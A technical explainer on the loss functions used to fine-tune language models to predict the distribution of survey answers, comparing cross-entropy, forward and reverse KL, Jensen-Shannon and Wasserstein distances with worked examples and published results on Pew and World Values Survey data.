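# Soft-label loss functions for fine-tuning language models on survey answer distributions

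## Survey answers as distributions a language model can learn

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Soft-label fine-tuning on survey data uses those probabilities to predict what share of a group will choose each answer to a question. Researchers give the model a description of the group and a multiple-choice question, compare its probabilities for the answers with the shares of the group that chose them, and adjust the model to narrow the gap. The loss function is the formula that measures this gap, so it determines what counts as a good prediction. Researchers want such predictions mainly because surveys are slow and expensive. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) propose using them to help pilot questions and decide which groups to over-sample,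 but not to replace respondents.

The worked example throughout is an invented survey question. Pollsters ask a group of people how strongly they agree that public transport should be free, and get the following answers.

| Option | Answer | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly disagree | 0.10 |
| 2 | Disagree | 0.20 |
| 3 | Neither | 0.25 |
| 4 | Agree | 0.35 |
| 5 | Strongly agree | 0.10 |

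These shares are the target distribution, p = (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.10). Its mean is 3.15 and its variance is 1.33. The most common answer is 4 (agree), but the median is 3 (no view either way).

### From a survey question to a training example

Each training example pairs a target with a plain-text input containing the group, the question and the lettered or numbered options. Suh and colleagues state the group as the answer to an earlier survey question (for instance, which part of the United States the respondent lives in), then add the new question with its lettered options and end with "Answer:". In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use countries as the groups and name the country in the question itself. In one example, the question is how interested someone from Andorra would be in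 politics, and the target is 15.16% very interested, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all.

The target is usually a weighted share and not a raw count. Samples over-represent some kinds of people, and polling organisations publish a weight for each respondent to correct for this. If respondent i gave answer xᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the share for option a is

p(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[xᵢ = a] / Σᵢ wᵢ

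where 1[xᵢ = a] equals 1 if the respondent chose a and 0 otherwise. Suppose two respondents with weight 0.5 agree and two with weight 1.5 disagree. The raw share agreeing is one half, but the weighted share is 1.0/4.0, or one quarter. Not everyone applies weights: Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, divide the number of people in a country who chose an option by the number who answered. Weighted or not, the shares are estimates from a sample, and the section on targets estimated from few respondents deals with their error.

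"Refused" has no place on a scale from agreement to disagreement, so researchers must also decide how to handle it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out of the distribution and compares refusal rates separately. Cao and colleagues drop such options altogether.

### Reading a distribution off the model

The model's side of the comparison comes from a single position in the text, the one where the first token of the answer would go. There the model produces a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual method picks out the logits z₁, …, zₙ of the n option tokens and applies the softmax function to those alone:

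qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over the options

Suppose the logits for "1" to "5" are 0, 1.10, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 1, 3, 4, 10 and 2, which add up to 20, so the predicted distribution is q = (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10). The model correctly predicts that "4" is the most common answer but gives it too much probability.

Taking probabilities over the whole vocabulary adds the exponentials of all other tokens to the denominator. If those add up to 5, the total is 25, and the five options get 0.04, 0.12, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.08. Their sum, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, is 0.80. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not answer options, such as "The" or a line break. The ratios between the options' probabilities are the same with either denominator.

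For training, though, the difference is real. Take cross-entropy, the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to people's answers. Each whole-vocabulary probability equals the option mass times qᵢ, so

cross-entropy over the vocabulary = cross-entropy over the options − ln(option mass)

In the example, the extra term is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. A whole-vocabulary loss therefore trains the model both to answer with an option and to distribute probability correctly among the options. An option-only loss trains only the distribution among options. Adding the same constant to all five option logits leaves this loss unchanged, so a model could reach q = p exactly and still begin a freely generated answer with something other than an option.

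How much this matters depends on how large the option mass is. Santurkar and colleagues checked it for nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and found an average of at least 30%, with notably higher values for models tuned on human feedback. Guo and colleagues found a much worse case. They showed models a reading-comprehension item with options A to D, then asked them to forecast how many readers in a hundred would get it right, choosing from five numbers. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter "A" and only about 5 × 10⁻¹² on the five numbers combined. Softmax over the five numbers still gives a plausible-looking distribution. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median option mass above one half and made the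 ranking better than chance. A low option mass is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the readout is useless. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, renormalised scores still ranked answers well even though the option mass was tiny.

A tokeniser may have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and adding their probabilities together can change which option ranks first. In an example from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with one variant at 0.40, although a model that writes its most likely token would choose the option at 0.40. Commercial services often return only the most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) works from the top 20 and fills in a provisional value for any option missing from them. Researchers who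 fine-tune an open model can avoid that problem because they have every logit.

The order and labels of the answer options are a more serious worry. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models strongly favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". Averaged over all orderings, the answers of base models (trained only to predict text) were nearly uniform whatever the question. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, also found that first-token probabilities gave fragile results. They varied the order and labels of the options and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models of 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software forced them to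 write out one valid option.

Those results concern models without survey training, and fine-tuning reduces the problem without removing it. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options for a fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, its similarity to the human distributions fell on all five test sets. On African countries it had not seen in training, for example, similarity fell from 0.881 to 0.820. They conclude that option order is not a major concern, which seems a little generous. The model scored 0.650 on those African countries before fine-tuning, so shuffling removed about a quarter of the gain. Across the five sets, it removed between roughly a tenth and a third.

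The training method is standard. The loss is a number that grows as q moves away from p. Its gradient measures how a small change to each adjustable number in the model would affect the loss, and training repeatedly changes those numbers in small steps that lower it. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to them.

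### Soft labels, hard labels and the missing correct answer

A soft label is a target that gives a whole distribution, such as p. A hard label puts 1 on a single option and 0 on the rest. Most multiple-choice training uses hard labels, which lose no information when a question has one correct answer, as a question about the boiling point of water does. Santurkar and colleagues point out that opinion questions have no such answer.

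Using the most common answer as the label discards the rest of the distribution. In the running example, the label would be (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which does not match the answers of 65% of the respondents. A model that learned this label perfectly would predict a variance of zero and a mean of 4, although the actual mean is 3.15. It would make the same prediction for a group in which 95% chose 4, because the label is the same whether the most common answer is a plurality or a consensus.

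Accuracy rewards a model for always giving the most common answer. For a randomly chosen respondent, always guessing 4 is correct 35% of the time. Drawing guesses from the true distribution is correct with probability 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.35² + 0.10², or 24.5%. A model that reproduces the group's distribution exactly therefore scores lower than one that always gives the most common answer.

With real data too, a model can get better at naming a group's most common answer and still predict the distribution of answers poorly. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models, each trained on the writing of one community. It cut the error in naming the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. Yet its predicted distributions were further from the human ones than a guess that gives every option the same probability (0.285 against 0.178 in Wasserstein distance,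 which the last part of this section explains).

A hard label can also be one real person's answer rather than the group's most common answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses such labels. Each prompt describes a demographic group, and the target is the answer one member chose. Since many respondents share a prompt, the same question appears with 4 as the target in some examples and 2 in others, in proportion to how people answered. The dataset as a whole therefore preserves the group's disagreement, even though each example contains only one answer. A separate section covers training on one answer at a time.

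The target distribution describes the group. A share of 0.35 for "Agree" does not mean that each member is 35% inclined to agree; most may be quite certain of their answers. To predict individuals, one would want to know more about each of them. Ahnert and colleagues start with individuals, predicting each person's answer from their listed attributes and then averaging within each subgroup.

### The surveys behind the data

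Much of the work on this problem draws on a few collections, including OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran with its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions, with answer distributions for 60 US demographic groups. Later studies often use only the 500 or so questions on which the groups disagree most, so their scores apply to contentious questions rather than survey questions in general.

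SubPOP, from Suh and colleagues, is a larger dataset meant for training. It pairs 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 groups, giving about 70,000 distributions. The 3,229 training questions come from later American Trends Panel polls. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and test whether a model has learned anything beyond one pollster's phrasing.

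The World Values Survey covers many countries rather than groups within one country. Its 2017–2022 wave reached more than 80,000 people in 66 countries. Cao and colleagues used 65 of those countries and held out some countries and topics for testing. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 questions from the same wave with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys to make GlobalOpinionQA.

### Two measures of distance

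Studies of these data mostly report two measures of how far q lies from p. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

where KL(p||m) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ), a quantity that the next section examines in detail. JSD is symmetric, equals zero only when the distributions match, and stays finite even if one of them gives an option no probability at all. Its largest value is ln 2, or 1 if the logarithms are to base 2. For the target p and the overconfident q above, it is 0.014.

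Some authors take the square root of the divergence, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, here 0.119. Papers subtract either the distance or the divergence from 1 to get a similarity score. Durmus and colleagues use the distance, while Cao and colleagues describe their score as using the divergence. The same pair of distributions would score 0.881 with the distance and 0.986 with the divergence, so readers need to know which measure each paper uses before comparing scores.

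JSD ignores the order of the options, so shuffling the five answers in the same way for p and q leaves it at 0.014. Santurkar and colleagues object to measures of this kind, using the example of a question that every respondent answers with "A great deal". Such a measure assigns the same error to a model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount" as to one that puts it all on "Not at all".

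They use Wasserstein distance instead, also known as earth mover's distance. To turn one distribution into the other, probability mass has to move between options, and the distance is the smallest possible total of mass multiplied by how far it moves. In the example, q has 0.15 too much on option 4 and 0.05 too little on each of options 1, 2 and 3. Moving 0.05 by one step, 0.05 by two and 0.05 by three gives a distance of 0.30. (The section on losses that use the order of a rating scale gives the formula and its gradient.) Santurkar and colleagues divide this by the largest possible distance, which is 4 here, to get 0.075. Others do not rescale it. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) reports values as high as 1.41, whereas a rescaled distance cannot exceed 1.

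Suh and colleagues give two reference points for interpreting these distances. On OpinionQA, a uniform guess is 0.178 from the human answers on average, and a fresh resample of the same respondents is 0.031 away. A model that scores 0.10 has closed about half of the gap between a uniform guess and the limit set by sampling noise.

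## Cross-entropy and KL divergence to the survey distribution

Most researchers who work with survey distributions train models with cross-entropy or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The two losses are equivalent for training when the target distribution is fixed. Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance are mostly used to evaluate finished models.

### Two formulas with the same gradient

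Written as a formula, cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

For the target p = (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.10) and the overconfident prediction q = (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10), it comes to 1.554 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Even a perfect prediction would not bring it to zero. With q = p the formula gives the entropy of the target, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 1.496 here and would be zero only if everyone gave the same answer. Forward KL measures the excess over that floor:

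KL(p||q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Since ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ, the sum splits into Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is −H(p), and −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is H(p, q). Rearranging gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

or, in the example, 1.554 = 1.496 + 0.058.

The entropy depends only on the survey, so it adds nothing to the gradient, and the two losses have the same gradient. Cao and colleagues nevertheless report worse results with cross-entropy than with KL, so their two runs must have differed in something besides the formula (discussed further in the section on experiments comparing the losses).

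KL is easier to interpret in a training log because its minimum is zero for every question, while the minimum cross-entropy varies by question. In the example, the overconfident prediction has a cross-entropy of 1.554, which is hard to judge without knowing that the minimum is 1.496. Its KL is the difference, 0.058, about half the 0.113 of a uniform guess.

### One step of training

The gradient is unusually simple. Under softmax, ln qᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the target shares sum to one, the cross-entropy becomes

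H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit zₖ gives −pₖ from the left-hand term and exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qₖ, from the other. So

∂H/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

Each logit moves in proportion to the error on its own option. In the example, the errors are (−0.05, −0.05, −0.05, +0.15, 0). If training adjusted the logits directly with a step size of 1, it would subtract these errors from the logits (0, 1.10, 1.39, 2.30, 0.69), raising the logits of options 1, 2 and 3 by 0.05 and lowering option 4's by 0.15. The new prediction would be (0.055, 0.166, 0.221, 0.453, 0.105), and the KL would fall from 0.058 to 0.032.

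Option 5 started with the right probability and its logit did not change, but its probability rose from 0.100 to 0.105 because the denominator shared by all the options shrank when option 4's logit fell. The next step would correct this increase.

Real training adjusts the model's weights, not the logits directly. It uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for each weight from the five errors. Because all questions share the same weights, a step that improves the prediction for one question can worsen the prediction for another.

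If the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, the same formula applies to every token, with a target of zero for tokens that are not options. In the earlier example, the options get 0.04, 0.12, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.08, and other tokens get the remaining 0.20. The errors on the options are now (−0.06, −0.08, −0.09, +0.05, −0.02), and those on the other tokens sum to +0.20. This first step therefore takes probability mostly from other tokens, such as "The", and only a little from option 4.

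### Why the true distribution gets the best score

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, justifies cross-entropy on the ground that it is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. This follows from the identity above once one knows that KL is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ gives

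−KL(p||q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

with equality only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Any departure from the true shares raises the expected loss.

Plausible-looking losses can fail this test. Suppose the loss on each person's answer were 1 minus the probability the model gave it. Matching the survey distribution exactly, q = p, would give an expected loss of 0.755. Putting all the probability on "Agree" would lower it to 0.65, so training would push the model towards a single answer. The logarithm prevents this because the loss on an answer grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero.

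The guarantee also holds when the model trains on one respondent's answer at a time, because averaging the log loss over individual answers gives the same cross-entropy as weighting it by each answer's share of respondents. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which describes a method for generating whole questionnaires, relies on this. Its models train on single answers, and the expected loss is still the entropy of the human distribution plus the forward KL.

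This guarantee applies to the model's probabilities, however, not to its single most likely answer. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on individual World Values Survey answers and then had the model give its most likely answer for each respondent. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, while the standard deviation of the predicted answers fell from 73% to 68% of that of the human answers. A model with perfect probabilities could also lose spread when only its most likely answers are used, so this fall is weak evidence against the loss function.

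### When the model cannot match the target

KL is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL:

KL(q||p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

For the example it is 0.056, almost the same as the forward value. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence all reach zero only at q = p, so a model that could match every target would end up with the same predictions under any of them. They differ in which errors they penalize lightly during training, and in which errors remain if the model never matches the targets.

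The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual description of forward KL as "mode covering" and reverse KL as "mode seeking". Forward KL penalizes the model for giving too little probability to answers that people give, so the model spreads its probability. Reverse KL penalizes the model only where it places probability, so the model can concentrate on one peak and leave out the rest. Suh and colleagues chose forward KL because it penalizes the model for underestimating an option that many people in a group choose.

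Both directions of KL can give a poor fit on a polarised question. Let the target be (0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45), and suppose the model can produce only the distribution of heads in four tosses of a coin, where no heads means option 1, four heads means option 5, and only the coin's bias can change. Minimising forward KL gives a fair coin, which matches the group's mean but predicts that 37.5% of people will answer "Neither" when only 2% do. Minimising reverse KL gives a heavily biased coin, which puts about 0.89 on one extreme and almost nothing on the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence is also lower for a lopsided coin (about 0.22) than for the fair one (about 0.35). *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) fits a single bell curve to a continuous target with two peaks and finds the same difference between the two KLs. A model trained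 with forward KL can therefore cover all the answers and still predict mostly moderate ones for a group split between the extremes.

A language model with a separate logit for each option can represent any distribution over a question's five options. But it may fail to distinguish two groups, either because the prompt contains too little information about them or because the model has not learned what the group label implies. It then has to give both groups the same prediction. Under forward KL, this prediction is the average of their distributions, which follows from setting the sum of the gradients q − p to zero. Under reverse KL, it is a geometric mean, computed by multiplying the two groups' shares for each option, taking the square root and rescaling so that the results sum to one.

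If one group's answer distribution is (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50) and another's is the reverse, the ordinary average gives "Neither" 0.10, its share in both groups, while the geometric mean raises it to 0.15. When the two groups are the same size, the ordinary average is exactly the result of polling everyone, which is a good reason to prefer forward KL when the model has little information about the groups.

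### Options that nobody chose

In small groups, there is often an option that nobody chose. Under forward KL, an option with a target share of zero adds nothing to the sum, because its log is multiplied by zero. Putting probability on that option still raises the loss, because it leaves less for the other options, and the gradient qₖ − 0 keeps pushing that probability down. The penalty is small. A model that puts 0.05 on an empty option and divides the rest in the target proportions has a KL of −ln 0.95, or about 0.051.

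Reverse KL is infinite when an option's survey share is zero, because the formula divides by that share and softmax never gives an option exactly zero probability. Researchers who use it have to replace zeros with a small positive number, and their choice affects the loss. If the model gives the empty option a probability of 0.05, that option adds 0.20 to the loss when the substitute is 0.001, but 0.54 when it is one in a million. Huang and colleagues write their survey loss with the model's distribution first, which makes it reverse KL, so it needs a positive share for every option in every subgroup.

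Forward KL penalizes the opposite error, where the model gives an answer too little probability, more heavily than reverse KL does. Suppose 10% of people strongly disagree and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.0001. This adds 0.69 to the forward KL and essentially nothing to the reverse KL. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite for both kinds of error.

### Starting from an overconfident model

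The three losses differ most in training when the model begins almost certain of one answer. The gradient of reverse KL in the logits is

∂KL(q||p)/∂zₖ = qₖ [ln(qₖ/pₖ) − KL(q||p)]

and that of Jensen-Shannon divergence, with m the average of p and q, is

∂JSD/∂zₖ = ½ qₖ [ln(qₖ/mₖ) − KL(q||m)]

Both contain the factor qₖ, so if the model gives an option almost no probability, that option's logit barely moves, however many people chose it. Forward KL has no such factor. The difference hardly matters for the mildly overconfident prediction used so far, where the gradient on option 4's logit is 0.150 under both reverse and forward KL. The table shows a model that starts with 0.996 on option 4 and 0.001 on each of the others. A negative number means that training raises the logit.

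| Option | Target | Prediction | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | −0.099 | −0.006 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.001 | −0.199 | −0.006 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.001 | −0.249 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.996 | +0.646 | +0.024 | +0.009 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.001 | −0.099 | −0.006 | −0.002 |

On option 4, the gradient of forward KL is about 27 times as large as that of reverse KL and about 69 times as large as that of Jensen-Shannon. AdamW, which both Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues use, rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, so it would undo much of a reduction that affected every question equally, but not one that varied between questions. In a mixed batch, the questions on which the model is confidently wrong would contribute least to the update under reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon, although they need the most correction.

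Instruction-tuned models often start in this state. Suh and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat tended to put most of its probability on a single letter such as "A". Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers on OpinionQA was 0.308, much worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. Training with forward KL reduced this to 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106 after the same training. The gap between the two models was larger on the General Social Survey, where the chat model ended at 0.148 and the base model at 0.121.

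### Order plays no part

Neither KL nor cross-entropy uses the positions of the options. Start from a perfect prediction and move 0.10 of probability from option 4 to option 5. Only two terms change:

KL = 0.35 ln(0.35/0.25) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.048

Moving the same 0.10 from option 4 to option 1 also raises the loss by 0.048, because options 1 and 5 have the same target share. But moving it to option 5 turns some agreement into strong agreement and raises the predicted mean from 3.15 to 3.25, while moving it to option 1 turns that agreement into strong disagreement and lowers the mean to 2.85.

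On a rating scale, KL can even penalize a more distant error less than a nearer one. Moving the 0.10 to option 2, two steps away, incurs a penalty of only 0.037, less than moving it one step to option 5, because option 2 has a larger share to begin with. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against KL for agreement scales because it ignores order.

Ignoring the order of the answer options is a limited drawback when KL is used for training, because the loss is still lowest at the true distribution, and a model that reaches that distribution gets the order right too. It still matters for the errors that remain, and survey models do have sizeable errors on new questions. As Suh and colleagues mention, ignoring order also lets the same loss work for questions whose options have no order, such as a choice between political parties.

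### Training on Pew polls

Suh and colleagues tested forward KL on a large scale within one country. They trained four base models on the Pew part of their SubPOP dataset, which draws on 53 polls and defines its groups by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. They used GPT-4o to lightly reword questions that made no sense outside the original questionnaire, and compared question texts to find any that also appeared in OpinionQA. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance before and after training, with the same style of prompt in both cases.

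| Model | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | General Social Survey before | General Social Survey after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was barely better than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between its initial distance from the survey distribution and the distance expected from resampling the respondents. For Llama-3-70B, it closed 41%. The larger model's distance was 0.035 lower before fine-tuning and 0.012 lower after, so training on survey data made up for most of the disadvantage of using a model a tenth the size.

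The gains on the General Social Survey are more persuasive because they were about as large, even though Pew does not run that survey. The models also improved on groups missing from the training data, such as age groups. With Llama-2-7B, the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096.

Showing a model survey results in the prompt worked less well than training on them. Suh and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B five similar questions with the group's real answer shares and asked it to write out a distribution for a new question. The distance between its predicted distributions and the real ones on OpinionQA was 0.166, worse than with no examples. The researchers suspect that the required JSON output format partly caused this.

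More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. Extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would reach 0.07 with 25 times as much data, a reduction of roughly 7% per doubling. This extrapolates far beyond the fourfold range used to fit the line. That much data would also require about 80,000 questions if the number of groups stays the same. At Pew's rate of about 20 polls a year, collecting them would take more than 60 years, so the data would have to come from other pollsters or from more groups per question.

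### Training on countries

Cao and colleagues applied a softmax over the option tokens alone and trained seven models on 46 countries' answers to 150 World Values Survey questions. They tested the models on eight African countries, eleven countries with medium GDP, and 61 unseen questions about politics. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. Llama3-8B-Instruct improved most, from an average of 0.613 to 0.823, while its base version went from 0.765 to 0.812. All seven models ended between 0.801 and 0.826 despite different starting scores, which matches the levelling that Suh and colleagues saw.

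New questions were much harder than new countries. After training, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.881 and 0.890 on the two sets of new countries with questions it had seen in training, but between 0.777 and 0.784 on unseen questions. On questions from a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, training raised its score from 0.617 to 0.767 for one set of countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for another.

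The familiar questions are an easier test than "unseen countries" suggests, because the model has already learned how 46 other countries answered them. Cao and colleagues measured how much the country contributes by replacing it in the prompt with a randomly chosen one. The trained Llama3-8B-Instruct still averaged 0.786. It therefore kept about four-fifths of its gain when the prompt named the wrong country, and that part must have come from learning what answers to such questions generally look like. Forward KL would produce this pattern in a model that only partly distinguishes countries, because it pulls predictions towards the average of the targets the model can't tell apart.

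Naming the right country improved results by about 0.055 on familiar questions and 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones. The paper's text puts the average performance loss from naming a random country at 16.7%, but its results table gives a mean difference of only 0.026 across the seven models. The 16.7% figure overstates how much the models had specialised by country.

For a familiar question, the obvious baseline for a trained model is the average answer of the training countries. Cao and colleagues report that this average scored only 0.509 on African countries, while the trained Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.826 even with the wrong country in its prompt. The gap is hard to explain, because a model given the wrong country can do little more than approximate an average, so the baseline should have scored much closer to it. Until someone recomputes the baseline, the comparison doesn't show how much the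 language model adds to simple averaging.

### Results on newer models

Later work confirms that training on survey distributions usually helps, though it clearly failed in one case. Jo trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with cross-entropy on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, using answer distributions for the whole population rather than for separate groups. The average Wasserstein distance on test questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

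Jo also checked how much of this improvement a simple correction for overconfidence could achieve. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, chosen to bring predictions closer to the human answers without retraining the model. A single temperature for all questions reached 0.17, which accounts for a little over half of the improvement, so much of the benefit of training with this loss comes from making an instruction-tuned model less certain. A separate temperature for each question reached 0.11, slightly better than the trained model, but this method can't predict answers to new questions because choosing each temperature requires the human answers to that question.

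The loss of certainty also hurt Jo's trained model on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge with one correct answer per question. The model spread its probability more widely and chose the right answer less often in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. Jo suspects that training on answer letters made the model less sure of letters in general.

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran Cao and colleagues' method on four models as a baseline for their own. They trained on 730 GlobalOpinionQA questions and tested on 1,191 others, covering 131 countries. They scored the results by Jensen-Shannon distance, so lower is better.

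| Model | Prompting alone | After KL training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 |

Three models improved, but Qwen2.5-7B became much worse. Wu and colleagues' own method averages predictions over many invented perspectives and uses no survey answers. It scored between 0.270 and 0.292 and beat the trained version of every model except Mistral-7B.

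Wu and colleagues report reading off the predictions at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten and may have made the trained models score worse. A model that had learned the running example perfectly would then appear to put 0.96 on "Agree", and its Jensen-Shannon distance from the target would be 0.50 instead of zero, which is close to the Qwen2.5-7B result. But the same temperature should have hurt Mistral-7B as well, and its score of 0.217 is good, so the temperature can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues had difficulty getting the training loss to converge for the original Qwen-7B, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues have only one run per model, so their results don't show whether the problem lies in the model, the training settings or the way the predictions were read off.

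Huang and colleagues tested whether training a language model on a small sample of answers to a question predicts the full survey results better than the sample alone. They used 20 questions from each of five surveys. The sample shares had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full results, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 for untrained models. Training on the sample gave 0.121 with Qwen3-4B, 0.119 with Qwen3-32B and 0.139 with Llama3-8B, so the sample shares alone provided almost all of the apparent gain over an untrained model.

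They also report results on unseen questions for Qwen3 models, but these aren't an independent replication. Their figures for prompting and standard token-level training match to three decimals the ones Cao and colleagues had published for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models.

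## Training on one answer at a time

The losses in the previous section need a table of answer shares, but a model can also train directly on the individual answers behind those shares. Each example has a hard label, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Researchers choose the hard labels in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the examples look alike.

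| Method | Labels in the running example |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | Always "Agree" |
| Repetition | 20 copies of the question, with 2, 4, 5, 7 and 2 copies labelled with options 1 to 5 |
| Fresh sampling | One answer drawn at random from p for each epoch (a full pass through the training data) |
| Real respondents | Each person's own answer, with that person's background in the prompt |

Training on the most common answer teaches the model the wrong distribution. The other three methods minimise, in expectation, the cross-entropy to the distribution of people's answers.

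### What each method minimises

With fresh sampling, the label y is option k with probability pₖ, so the expected loss is

E[−ln q_y] = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ = H(p, q)

This is the soft-label cross-entropy, which is lowest at q = p.

With repetition, if nₖ of the N copies have label k, the average loss over the copies is −Σₖ (nₖ/N) ln qₖ, the cross-entropy to the shares nₖ/N. In the running example, N = 20 makes these shares exactly equal to p. Real shares are rarely exact multiples of 1/N, and rounding can shift each one by up to 1/(2N). With 50 copies, an answer that 0.8% of people chose gets no copies. A soft label merges the copies into one example with the same loss, which works because they all have the same prompt and so the same prediction.

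For real respondents, let x be the background in the prompt and s(x) the share of the group with that background. The expected loss is

Σₓ s(x) · H(p(·|x), q(·|x))

Each term is lowest when the prediction for a background equals the distribution of answers among people with that background. Averaging those predictions over the group's members gives Σₓ s(x) p(·|x), which is p. Recovering the group's distribution from a model trained this way therefore requires averaging its predictions over a realistic mix of members. A prompt that describes only the group doesn't need this averaging.

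A model trained on real respondents' answers also learns the raw shares unless each person's loss is multiplied by their survey weight. Large groups also count for more. In one Pew poll that Suh and colleagues describe, 37.8% of the sample lived in the South and 0.6% were atheists, so training on everyone's answers would give southerners about 63 times the influence of atheists. Suh and colleagues instead use soft labels, with the same number of examples for every group. The choice matters only when the model can't fit every group perfectly, because it then affects which errors remain.

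Using the most common answer as the label changes the loss to −ln q₄, which is lowest when "Agree" has all the probability. A prediction of 0.99 for "Agree" and 0.0025 for each other option has a loss of only 0.01 on this label, but its cross-entropy to the real answers is 3.90, much worse than the 1.61 of a uniform guess. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) likewise objects that majority labels for ambiguous images force a model into false confidence.

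In practice, a model often can't predict which answer will be the most common, so it spreads its probability across the options. It learns the chance that each option is the most common answer rather than the share of people who choose it. If "Agree" were the most common answer to every question of some type, with 35% of responses each time, the model would learn to give it 100%.

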